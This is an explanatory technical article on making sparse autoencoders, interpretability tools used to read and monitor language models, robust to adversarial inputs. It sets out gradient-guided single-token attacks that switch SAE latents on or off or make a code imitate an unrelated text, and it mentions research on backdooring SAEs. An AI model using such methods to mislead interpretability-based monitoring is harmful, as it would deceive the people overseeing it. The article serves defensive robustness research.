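# Training sparse autoencoders to be robust to adversarial inputs

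## Sparse autoencoders, sparse codes and adversarial inputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model or an image model, to read its internal state. At each layer, the larger network holds one vector, called an activation, for every token of text or patch of an image. The SAE turns each activation into a much longer vector that is almost entirely zeros. This longer vector is the code, each of its coordinates is a latent, and the set of non-zero latents is the support. Researchers usually label a latent with a concept after looking at the inputs that make it non-zero. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks' computations in terms people can understand. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed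 138 studies of SAEs in natural language processing alone.

The labels help only if the latents respond to the concept and not to something incidental. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered slightly to produce a wrong result. If changing one word can switch latents on and off without changing what the text means to a reader, the code will mislead anyone who uses it to search for a concept or monitor a model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity to small input changes among the open doubts about SAEs. The goal of robust training is to remove this sensitivity while preserving what makes SAEs useful.

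### Superposition

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes the network hard to interpret. Most SAE research starts from an explanation that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* after studying very small networks. They proposed that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which they called superposition. In a space of 512 dimensions, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so if a network stores several thousand concepts as directions, some of the directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference, because an activation that points along one concept's direction also points partly along its neighbours'. This interference is tolerable when concepts are sparse, meaning that any one input contains only a few of them and two overlapping concepts seldom occur together. It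 is a hypothesis that large models work this way throughout. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs could be useful even if the hypothesis is partly false, provided that a faithful and sparse description of the activations exists.

### From activation to code

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, the encoder computes the code z and the decoder computes a reconstruction x̂:

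z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The matrix E has one row per latent, and Ex + b gives every latent a score. The activation function σ keeps some scores and sets the rest to zero. The matrix D, called the dictionary, has one column per latent. The reconstruction is the sum of the active latents' columns, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant offset c. SAE sizes vary widely. The main experiments in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) use activations of 512 numbers from a small open language model, with 4,096 latents, of which 64 are active at a time. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

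In the basic version, training minimizes the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, weighted by a constant λ. The second term pushes latents towards zero. It also shrinks the ones that ought to be active: Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues give the example of an SAE with a single latent and λ = 1, which reconstructs an activation of 1 as ½ because that value minimizes the loss. Researchers also hold the dictionary's columns at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty for nothing, by making the latents smaller and the columns longer.

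Much of the later work on SAEs replaced the activation function. Suppose five latents receive the scores (2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5). Three common activation functions turn these scores into three different codes.

| Activation function | Rule | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | keep every positive score | (2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0) |
| TopK with K = 2 | keep the two largest scores | (2.0, 1.1, 0, 0, 0) |
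| JumpReLU with threshold 0.8 | keep every score above 0.8 | (2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0, 0) |

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, fixes the number of active latents and so needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced it to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* because a latent's score is often low but still positive when its concept is absent. ReLU lets these false positives through, and lowering the bias to remove them would also shrink the true detections. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) combines the two approaches. Its SAE fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs during training, then switches to a fixed threshold, which makes it a JumpReLU SAE in use.

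These activation functions respond differently to an attack. If the third score in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the ReLU latent falls by 0.2, the JumpReLU latent drops from 0.9 to zero, and the TopK code stays the same. If the third score instead rises to 1.15, the third latent displaces the second in the TopK code, so two latents change at once. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, whereas a TopK latent is active in a wedge whose edges depend on the competing latents. To turn a latent on or off, an attacker has to push the activation across one of these boundaries.

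### The code that the encoder approximates

The dictionary by itself already determines what a good code would be. The most literal demand is for the code with at most k active latents that reconstructs x best, but Mendoza-Smith notes that this problem is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an efficient exact method for all cases. The usual substitute is the Lasso:

minimize ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over all codes z

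This is essentially the training loss with the dictionary held fixed and the encoder removed. It is convex, so standard iterative algorithms reach the minimum. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe SAE training as an attempt to approximate the Lasso solution in a single forward pass. Predicting the code this way is amortized inference, whereas solved inference runs the iterative algorithm for each activation.

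A single encoder pass can compute the Lasso code if the dictionary's columns are orthogonal and of length one, and latents cannot be negative. The Lasso then gives latent i the value dᵢ·x − λ, or zero if that is negative, where dᵢ is the latent's column. A ReLU encoder computes the same values if its rows are the dictionary's columns and its biases are −λ. The two codes can differ when columns overlap. Suppose two columns of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the activation equals the first column, and λ = 0.1. The ReLU encoder activates both latents, with values 0.90 and 0.89. The Lasso gives 0.90 and 0, because after subtracting the first latent's contribution, the remainder's dot product with the second column is only 0.099, below the 0.1 needed to activate the second latent. A trained encoder can find better rows than these, but it still computes each latent without first subtracting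 what the others explain. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder of this simple form always leaves some gap from the optimal code. The Lasso code is optimal but can still be sensitive to small changes in the activation. In this example, a change of length about 0.007 in the right direction activates the second latent.

### Coherence and the restricted isometry constant

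The trouble in that example lies in the dictionary, and two quantities describe it. The coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different columns, here 0.99. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, include low coherence in their formal statement of the hypothesis on which SAEs rest. The restricted isometry constant δₖ extends the idea from pairs of columns to larger sets. It is the smallest number for which

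(1 − δₖ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖²

holds for every z with at most k non-zero entries. Near 0, decoding preserves the length of every sparse vector; near 1, some sparse vectors almost vanish.

The code (1, 0) means "only the first concept", and the code (0, 1) means "only the second". Their difference, (1, −1), has length 1.41. When the two columns have cosine 0.99, decoding shrinks this length to 0.14. The squared length falls from 2 to 0.02, so δ₂ is 0.99. Two codes with no active latent in common therefore correspond to activations only 0.14 apart, and anyone who can move the activation that far can swap one concept for the other. If the columns were orthogonal, the distance would be 1.41. Chaudhry and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Lasso codes in general. Their estimate of the code's sensitivity to changes in the activation grows without limit as the dictionary becomes more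 coherent.

For two columns, the restricted isometry constant equals the coherence, but for larger sets they can differ sharply. Three unit-length columns 120 degrees apart in a plane have a coherence of only 0.5, yet the code (1, 1, 1) decodes to zero, so δ₃ is 1. The restricted isometry constant is therefore more informative, but nobody can compute it at a realistic size. For 4,096 columns, coherence requires about eight million comparisons, while checking δ₆₄ directly would require examining more than 10¹⁴¹ sets of columns. Mendoza-Smith notes that certifying such a condition is NP-hard. This makes theorems that assume a small constant hard to apply to any particular SAE.

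### Three places to apply a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change of limited size that an attacker chooses to do the most damage, for instance to alter as much of the support as possible or to turn off one particular latent. The size limit is the attacker's budget. Random noise of the same size is a far weaker test, because in a space of hundreds of dimensions it seldom points in a harmful direction, whereas an attacker searches for one. For a language model, the attacker can search at three levels.

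An ordinary user controls the tokens a language model receives. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore defines attacks on tokens. The language model maps a sequence of tokens to an activation, the SAE maps the activation to a code, and the size of a perturbation is the number of single-token insertions, deletions or replacements. Such attacks are realistic but awkward to compute, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts.

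A language model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. An attacker with access to the model's internals can use gradients to find the most effective small shifts to these embeddings. The shifted embeddings usually don't match any text that someone could type. Pixels play the same role in an image model, but anyone can submit an altered image.

At the level of activations, the attacker adds a small vector directly to x, which tests the SAE without the language model. Mathematical guarantees are easiest to prove at this level, but they do not automatically carry over to the others. A guarantee against every change to x smaller than r covers a token edit only if the edit changes x by less than r, and the layers before the SAE can turn a single replaced word into a large change in x.

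### What robustness may cost

An encoder that returned the same code for every activation would be robust to any attack, but useless. Claims of robustness should therefore be reported with measures of how well the SAE still works, and three such measures are common.

Explained variance measures reconstruction. It is one minus the ratio of the SAE's mean squared error to the error of always predicting the average activation, so the encoder with the constant code scores zero at best. Many studies add a behavioural measure, loss recovered. They replace the activation with its reconstruction and compare the language model's prediction error with that of the intact model and that of the model with the activation set to zero. Gao and colleagues warn that the zeroed model predicts so poorly that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet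 GPT-4 with the reconstructions inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

L0 is the average number of active latents per input. A method can increase explained variance by activating more latents, so a fair comparison between a robust and an ordinary SAE holds L0 equal. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained and compared more than 200 SAEs. They found that a lower L0 often makes the latents easier for people to understand, while a higher L0 improves reconstruction, and they suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. High explained variance at a low L0 still does not establish that an SAE is good, because an SAE with unlimited latents could explain nothing and yet reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, by storing each activation as its own decoder column.

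The third measure, interpretability, concerns whether latents have meanings that a person could state. Because an SAE can have millions of latents, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that uses language models to interpret them. Karvonen and colleagues use a version of it. For each latent, the pipeline collects text passages on which the latent is active and highlights the active tokens. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports using ten passages with the strongest activity and five sampled with a preference for stronger activity, each 21 tokens long. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what the latent detects. A judge model then receives the description and 14 new passages without highlights, four that activate the latent and ten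 chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the share of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly.

A judge that always answered "none" would score about 0.71, because the latent is normally inactive on the ten random passages. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average of 0.839 for a widely used SAE with 65,000 latents, which is only about 0.13 above that baseline. Chanin also repeated the procedure with different random seeds and found that two single scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores varied more when they changed the procedure itself. For one of their two language models, the choice of text corpus accounted for half of the variation in scores of this type, while the design of the SAE accounted for at most 11%.

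A related method, fuzzing, shows the judge passages with some tokens marked and asks whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule that counts the marks, without using the description, reached an accuracy of 0.969 on stored tests where language-model judges reached 0.838. This shortcut isn't possible in SAEBench, whose passages have no marks, and Chen did not find that published rankings were wrong. Still, a robust SAE's score is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the score of an ordinary SAE from the same procedure. All of these procedures use ordinary text, so a high score is not evidence of how an SAE behaves under attack.

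### Four families of remedy

Adversarial training trains the encoder to return the same code when its input is perturbed, ideally by the worst perturbation that can be found within the budget. Lipschitz methods limit the largest ratio between a change in the code and the change in the activation that caused it, which bounds how much any small perturbation can change the code. Margin methods move the scores of active and inactive latents away from the boundary between them, so that an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change which latents are active. Solved inference computes each code from the dictionary by optimization instead of using the encoder's prediction.

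## What it means for a sparse code to be robust

Lipschitz methods protect the latents' values and margin methods protect the support, but neither depends on what the latents mean. "Robust" can therefore refer to the latents' values, their support, or their meaning, and an SAE can be robust in one of these senses without the others.

The encoder maps the original input to a code z and the perturbed input to a code z′. The code is robust in its values if ‖z′ − z‖ stays below a small tolerance for every perturbation within the budget. It is robust in its support if the same latents are active in both codes or, more loosely, if most of them are. It is robust in its labels if each latent is still active exactly when its concept is present in the perturbed input. Label robustness can't be checked against the original code, so someone has to judge what the perturbed input means.

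Suppose a code has a latent for insider trading at 3.0 and a latent for newspapers at 0.02. A perturbation that lowers the insider-trading latent to 1.0 changes the code a lot but leaves its support the same. Lowering the newspaper latent to zero changes the support, even though the code moves by only 0.02, and makes the code inaccurate if the text still mentions a newspaper.

All three senses concern a single SAE with fixed weights. They do not cover whether a second training run would find the same latents, or the threat of tampering with an SAE's weights, which *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) examines.

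### How codes respond to harmless changes

Researchers have measured each kind of robustness without an attacker, by changing inputs in ways that preserve their meaning. An attacker free to choose among these changes can do at least as much damage.

The values of the latents matter most when another program computes with them. A linear classifier multiplies each latent by a weight and adds up the results, so its score can cross the decision threshold even if no latent switches on or off. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) took 1,000 English prompts and added irrelevant context or formatting, or made small edits to wording and punctuation. They compared the codes before and after at a token the changes left in place. In all 27 SAEs they tested, context and formatting produced larger recurring shifts than the local edits did. For two of the models,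 they also trained linear classifiers on the codes to recognise unsafe prompts. The latents that shifted repeatedly contributed far more to changes in the classifier's score than other latents with similar weights (on average, 0.240 against 0.022 for Gemma 3 4B). Protecting only the latents with the largest weights would therefore miss much of the problem. Their measure does not distinguish latents that switch on or off from latents that only change in strength.

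Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases to test the robustness of the support, the set of active latents. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, they trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted how often a latent that was active on a text was still active on its paraphrase. In an SAE with 12,288 latents and K = 128, latents that respond to at least half of all inputs stayed active 96% of the time. Rare latents, which respond to between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, stayed active only 58% of the time, and 47% on a larger set of texts not used for tuning. A latent in these SAEs can become inactive because other latents outscore it and it drops out of the top 128. It can also stay in the top 128 but have its score fall to zero or below, in which case a ReLU after the selection removes it. Huang and colleagues encoded the average of a text's token activations, so the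 rates may differ when tokens are encoded one at a time, as is usual.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) came closest to testing labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, had it write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. They tested an SAE with a million latents for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, and judged 83% of actual examples the same way. This suggests that most of the failures were due to the latents rather than the new passages. The test detects latents that fail to activate on their concept, but not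 latents that activate on something else. It also left out about four-fifths of the latents in the sample, because they activated too rarely or did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

### When a good code should change

"He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price" differ by one word and have opposite meanings. For *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) built 350 such pairs in English and looked for latents whose activity differs between the two versions. In the 150 pairs on which they inspected the latents' activity, one latent in an SAE for Gemma 3 4B was active on every "not" and "cannot" in the negated sentences and almost never active in the affirmative ones. A latent for Qwen3.5 9B was active on the closing full stop of 107 negated sentences and of no affirmative sentence, although the full stop is the same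 token in both. The models also use these directions. When Nguyen and colleagues added or subtracted either latent's dictionary column during translation, the translation changed from affirmative to negative or the reverse in more than 90% of cases.

Inserting "not" is a one-token edit, which fits within the smallest budget a token-level attack can have. With perfect robustness in values at that budget, the negation latent could not rise by more than the tolerance, and with perfect robustness in support it could not switch on at all. Either way, the code would describe refusal and consent identically. Only the label standard is right here, because under it the code is wrong if the negation latent stays off.

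The same conflict has done measurable harm in image classification. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a handwritten-digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of test images correctly as long as an attacker changed no pixel's brightness by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits by hand, within that limit, until people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of these images, because the guarantee had made it ignore changes that mattered. They also prove that constructing a distance measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The number of edited tokens is not such a measure, since a faithful paraphrase may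 change every word, and adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning.

Sometimes the support should grow when the input changes. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after an adjective, as in "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should stay on and some latents for the colour should join them. But typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents switched off, and more switched off with each further adjective. A TopK SAE cannot meet this ideal if all its K places are taken, because every new latent displaces an old one.

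Not all of these losses are errors. A latent for yellow objects might replace a more general one, which would make the code more specific but not false. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the loss, because SAEs whose training discourages such replacements behaved much like the rest. A synonym can also rightly change the support, because some rare latents may encode wording or syntax, as Huang and colleagues point out. For example, a latent for the word "film" should switch off when a writer replaces that word with "movie".

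Users of an SAE therefore care about the labels, but checking labels takes a lot of work, so most experiments measure values or supports instead. How informative these measurements are depends on whether the edits preserved the relevant concepts.

### Attacks that change one token

The most direct evidence about attacks on language models comes from *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Li, Srinivas, Bhalla and Lakkaraju released in 2025 and published at EACL in March 2026. They attacked existing SAEs with 16,000 to 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The texts were harmful requests, news headlines, sentences from film reviews, and sentences about art and science. Each setting had 200 pairs of texts, and the attacker could add or replace a single token. They followed each text with a short prompt for a summary,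 so that one activation could represent the whole text.

Li and colleagues distinguish attacks on the population of latents from attacks on an individual latent. A population attack tries to change as many of the strongest latents as possible. If Iₖ(z) is the set of the k latents with the highest values in a code z, the overlap between the original and the perturbed code is

|Iₖ(z) ∩ Iₖ(z′)| / k

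which is a graded version of robustness in support. An individual attack tries to switch one chosen latent on or off. Both kinds come in an untargeted form, in which the attacker only wants to get away from the original code, and a targeted form, in which the attacker wants to imitate the code of a second, unrelated text. The search uses the model's gradients to shortlist promising tokens, tries out a sample of them, and keeps the one that serves the attacker's goal best.

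Changing one token in an untargeted population attack reduced the overlap with the original text's strongest latents to roughly 20–30%. The headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" kept 23.8% of its strongest latents when "UITableView", a term from app programming, replaced "Depot". Unrelated texts have about as much in common. In four examples of targeted attacks, the original and the unrelated text had an overlap of 27% to 29% before the attack began. Targeted attacks could raise this overlap. When "defenses" replaced "sales" in "Federated sales decline in August", the overlap with a headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj rose from 27% to 61%.

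In the individual attacks, Li and colleagues manipulated over 60% of the latents they selected, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a latent off. They consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest activation on the original text. They attribute this to many of these latents being dead, meaning that no input activates them. Targeted attacks avoid this problem because the attacker picks latents that the second text activates. All these rates are averages over attacks at different positions in the text, and the search ran on a single GPU, so an attacker with more computing power and a free choice of position would probably do better.

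For comparison, Li and colleagues had a language model produce 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. On average the overlap fell by about 30%, to between 66% and 73% depending on the SAE, but no selected latent switched on or off. This is little evidence of robustness for the low-activation latents that stayed off, since the attack could not switch them on either. Strongly active latents also survived the synonym changes, but the attack switched them off in about nine cases out of ten, so a test with random synonyms would badly overstate their robustness.

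These results about supports only partly carry over to labels. The attacker's budget limits the number of tokens but not the change in meaning. "Federated defenses decline in August" makes a different claim from the original headline, and if "UITableView" switches on a latent for programming, that latent is correct. Both changes lower the overlap and so count as damage. Li and colleagues give an example closer to a false label, using a latent from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, that responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". When they replaced "several" with "Mesozoic" earlier in a sentence containing "hurled", the latent switched off at "hurled", even though that word was unchanged. They give such examples for two latents but report no rate, so it remains unknown how often attacks produce false labels.

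### How far the activation moved

Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks succeed "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". If so, the fragility is in the SAE rather than the language model, and better training of the SAE could solve most of the problem. How much the remedies can achieve therefore depends on whether this conclusion is correct.

Li and colleagues relied mainly on linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the language model's activations. For each dataset, they trained a probe to detect one broad concept: whether a request is harmful, whether a headline is about business, whether a review is positive, or whether a text concerns art or the humanities. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then applied each probe to 600 attacked texts and measured how much more often it missed the concept. The increase ranged from 0 to 4.5 percentage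 points across the three models and four datasets. They also read the models' summaries of original and attacked texts, and found that the summaries rarely showed any trace of the inserted tokens.

This is good evidence that the broad concept survived, but it does not measure how far the activation moved. A linear probe computes w·x + b for an activation x and classifies the concept as present if the result is positive. When an attack moves the activation by Δx, the result changes by w·Δx, so movement at right angles to w has no effect, however large it is. Activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 dimensions, and the directions at right angles to w span 4,095 of them. Even along w, the activation can move a long way before the result changes sign.

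The comparison between probe and SAE is also uneven. The probe detects only whether a request is harmful, which a single odd word should seldom affect, since a request for help with a crime is still harmful if one of its words makes no sense. The overlap depends on many latents, most of which represent something much narrower. A fairer test would train the same kind of probe on the SAE's codes. If it also kept working under attack, the codes would have preserved the broad concept just as the activations did, and the contrast between a stable model and a fragile SAE would largely disappear.

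When Li and colleagues repeated the population attacks at different depths of the models, untargeted attacks became more effective in deeper layers. They attribute this to the language model rather than the SAEs, arguing that small changes to the input can lead to disproportionate changes in the activations. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the activations barely change.

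### The model's part and the encoder's part

An edit to the text reaches the code only through the activation. If it moves the activation by Δx and the code by Δz, then

‖Δz‖ = (‖Δz‖ / ‖Δx‖) × ‖Δx‖

The language model determines ‖Δx‖, the distance the activation moves. The ratio in brackets is how much the encoder amplifies that movement, and it is the only part that training the SAE can change. Suppose an edit moves the code by 20. If the activation moved by 1, the encoder amplified the change twentyfold, and training has much to correct. If the activation moved by 40, the encoder already halved the change, and most of the movement came from the model. Both cases could produce the same 25% overlap.

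Two studies of image models show that the model itself can account for much of the change in the code. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes attacks on CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with captions. The experiment replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model on them. The model still classified 86% to 99% of clean images correctly, depending on the layer, but only 1% to 11% of attacked images. The damage passed through the code, so it must already have been in the activation. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports attacks on a model that answers questions about images. The difference between the original and the attacked activation usually involved hundreds of latents, with no visible connection to the answer that the attacker wanted.

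In both studies, however, the attacker tried to change the model's output, which can hardly change unless the activations do. Li and colleagues instead tried to change the code, and their search could exploit any weakness in the encoder. The image results therefore show that an attack can move activations substantially, but not how far the activations moved in the attacks on Gemma and Llama.

Evidence from ordinary text is mixed. Bolik and colleagues found that the overlap between two words' supports follows the similarity of the underlying activations more closely than it follows human judgements of similarity, as one would expect if the encoder mostly reflects what the model does. They also examined the scores of noun latents that an adjective had switched off. Among those that had been active in an earlier layer, about 80% had scores near zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative.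 For SAEs with a learned threshold, though, "near zero" includes every positive score below the threshold. The category therefore includes both latents whose direction was gone from the activation because the model removed it and latents that fell just below the threshold, which a different encoder might have kept.

Token-level studies could resolve this ambiguity by reporting ‖Δx‖ / ‖x‖, the relative movement of the activation, next to the overlap. They could also add a random vector of the same length as Δx to the original activation and measure how much of the support survives. An attack applied directly to the activation avoids the ambiguity because the attacker fixes ‖Δx‖, so any difference between two SAEs must come from the SAEs. It tests exactly what training can improve, but an edit to the text may still move the activation beyond the budget. An SAE that then returned the old code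 would be describing an activation the model no longer has.

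## Why a stable code can cost reconstruction

If the code stays the same while the activation moves, the reconstruction also stays the same, so it cannot match both the old and new activations. How stable a code can be therefore depends on how much reconstruction error is acceptable. The derivation below makes this exact for SAEs. It needs only the triangle inequality and does not come from a published paper, but mathematicians have proved closely related results for image reconstruction.

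### The reconstruction-stability inequality

Let x and x′ be two activations, for example before and after an attack. The encoder maps them to the codes z and z′, which the decoder turns into the reconstructions x̂ = Dz + c and x̂′ = Dz′ + c. The reconstruction errors have lengths e = ‖x − x̂‖ and e′ = ‖x′ − x̂′‖.

One route from x to x′ passes through both reconstructions. The leg from x to x̂ has length e. The leg from x̂ to x̂′ has length ‖D(z − z′)‖, because the offset c cancels, and the leg from x̂′ to x′ has length e′. A straight line is never longer than a detour, so

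‖x − x′‖ ≤ e + e′ + ‖D(z − z′)‖

When the two codes are equal, the last term is zero and the errors add up to at least the distance between the activations, so at least one error is half that distance or more. The argument uses only the decoder, so it holds for any encoder and for codes computed by optimization.

Rearranging the inequality shows that the reconstruction must move by at least ‖x − x′‖ − e − e′. If a one-word edit moves a language model's activation a long way, an accurate SAE's reconstruction must also move a long way, however its encoder was trained.

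### How far the code must move

An autoencoder's decoder can, in general, turn a tiny change in the code into a large change in the output, as *Ensuring Topological Data-Structure Preservation under Autoencoder Compression due to Latent Space Regularization* (2023) points out. An SAE's decoder is linear, which limits this amplification, and the restricted isometry constant describes the limit.

If each code has at most k active latents, the difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. For this reason, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use the constant of order 2k to decide whether a dictionary keeps sparse codes distinguishable. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, applying the triangle inequality in both directions gives

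(‖x − x′‖ − e − e′) / √(1 + δ₂ₖ) ≤ ‖z − z′‖ ≤ (‖x − x′‖ + e + e′) / √(1 − δ₂ₖ)

If the activation moves by 1, both errors are 0.05, and δ₂ₖ is 0.1, then the code moves by between 0.86 and 1.16. With a well-spread dictionary, an accurate sparse code moves about as far as the activation.

Real dictionaries are probably less well spread. Mendoza-Smith used an SAE with activations of 512 numbers and 4,096 latents, 64 of them active. If the columns of a dictionary that size pointed in random directions, a typical set of 128 columns would stretch vectors by a factor between about 0.5 and 1.5, according to standard random-matrix theory. A perfectly accurate code would then move between 0.67 and 2 times as far as the activation. But an attacker can look for atypical sets. Some limits that hold for every set are easy to compute, but they are weak. One is the largest singular value of D, which is at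 least 2.8 at this size, so the most it can guarantee is that the code moves at least about a third as far as the activation. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, point out that the coherence also gives an upper bound on the restricted isometry constant. The standard bound on δ₂ₖ is 2k − 1 times the coherence. With 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions, the coherence is at least 0.04, so this bound is above 5 and can guarantee at most that the code moves at least about 0.4 times as far as the activation.

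Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, propose checking the restricted isometry condition only on pairs of supports that occur in the data. They report that dictionaries learned in practice satisfy this approximate version. This is reassuring for ordinary inputs, but an attack may produce supports that never occur in ordinary data.

A dictionary with poorly spread directions can also make a code look more stable than it is. If 100 latents share one direction and each rises by 0.01, the reconstruction moves by 1 but the code moves by only 0.1. A fair comparison of two SAEs should therefore include both ‖D(z − z′)‖ and ‖z − z′‖.

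### The price of ignoring a perturbation

If the activations are scaled so that their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1, an SAE with an explained variance of 0.76 has an average squared error of 0.24, or an error of length 0.49. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.2 at right angles to this error and the SAE's code stays the same. The reconstruction then stays the same too, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared error rises to 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28, and explained variance falls to 0.72.

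Explained variance depends on the direction of the perturbation. It falls to 0.52 if the perturbation points along the existing error, and rises to 0.92 if it points the opposite way, because the activation then moves towards the old reconstruction. In hundreds of dimensions, a random perturbation is almost always nearly perpendicular to the error, so the table below still assumes a right angle and varies the accuracy of the SAE.

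| Explained variance before | Length of error | Explained variance if the code stays the same | Growth of squared error | Least movement of the reconstruction if both errors keep their original length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1.2 times | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 1.4 times | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 5 times | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.959 | 41 times | 0.14 |

Ignoring the perturbation always lowers explained variance by 0.04. For the least accurate SAE, this adds little to an already large error. The inequality is also loose for this SAE. Two errors of 0.49 add up to 0.98, nearly five times the distance of 0.2, so this level of accuracy does not require the code to change. The inequality is tight for the most accurate SAE, whose reconstruction must move at least 0.14 when the input moves 0.2. Leaving its code unchanged would multiply its squared error by 41.

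Any one pair of activations can have the slack shown in the first rows, but all pairs cannot have it at once. Two random activations are typically about 1.41 apart, so eight steps of at most 0.2 connect them. If no such step changed the code, all activations would share one code, and the SAE would explain none of their variance. So the code has to change somewhere, either gradually or by jumps in regions where few activations lie.

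### Related theorems

In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) studied networks that reconstruct an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, as medical scanners do. They prove that if a network reconstructs two images, x and x′, to within η, and the images' measurements differ by at most η, then the network's local Lipschitz constant, over measurement changes up to a size ε ≥ η, is at least (‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/ε. In one of their experiments, the two images differed by a small tumour with norm 0.4, but the measurements differed by only 0.0056. A network that reconstructs both images exactly must amplify this difference about 72-fold. Small perturbations of the measurements made their trained network add the tumour to the healthy image or remove it from the other. A classical method based on sparsity missed the tumour.

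SAE reconstruction is a milder case, because the encoder receives the whole activation. In *To be or not to be stable, that is the question* (2022), Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues prove a trade-off between accuracy and stability for problems with no missing measurements. If the network's task is to return its input, their theorem implies that a perturbation p adds at least (1 − 2η/‖p‖) times its length to the worst-case error relative to the clean signal. A perfectly accurate network (η = 0) must therefore pass on the whole perturbation, but it need not amplify it. *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (2022) similarly notes that if the network's Lipschitz constant is small, the reconstruction is also insensitive to small but real changes in the signal.

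The encoder must again amplify small differences if it has to find the right code as well as a good reconstruction. There are more latents than dimensions, so recovering z from Dz means solving for more unknowns than there are measurements. Gottschling and colleagues describe the restricted isometry property as a safeguard against this kind of instability. The earlier pair of columns with cosine similarity 0.99 lacks this property. Their codes are ten times as far apart as their activations, so an encoder that gets both codes right must amplify the difference tenfold. Good reconstruction alone does not require this amplification, since either code reconstructs both activations to within 0.14.

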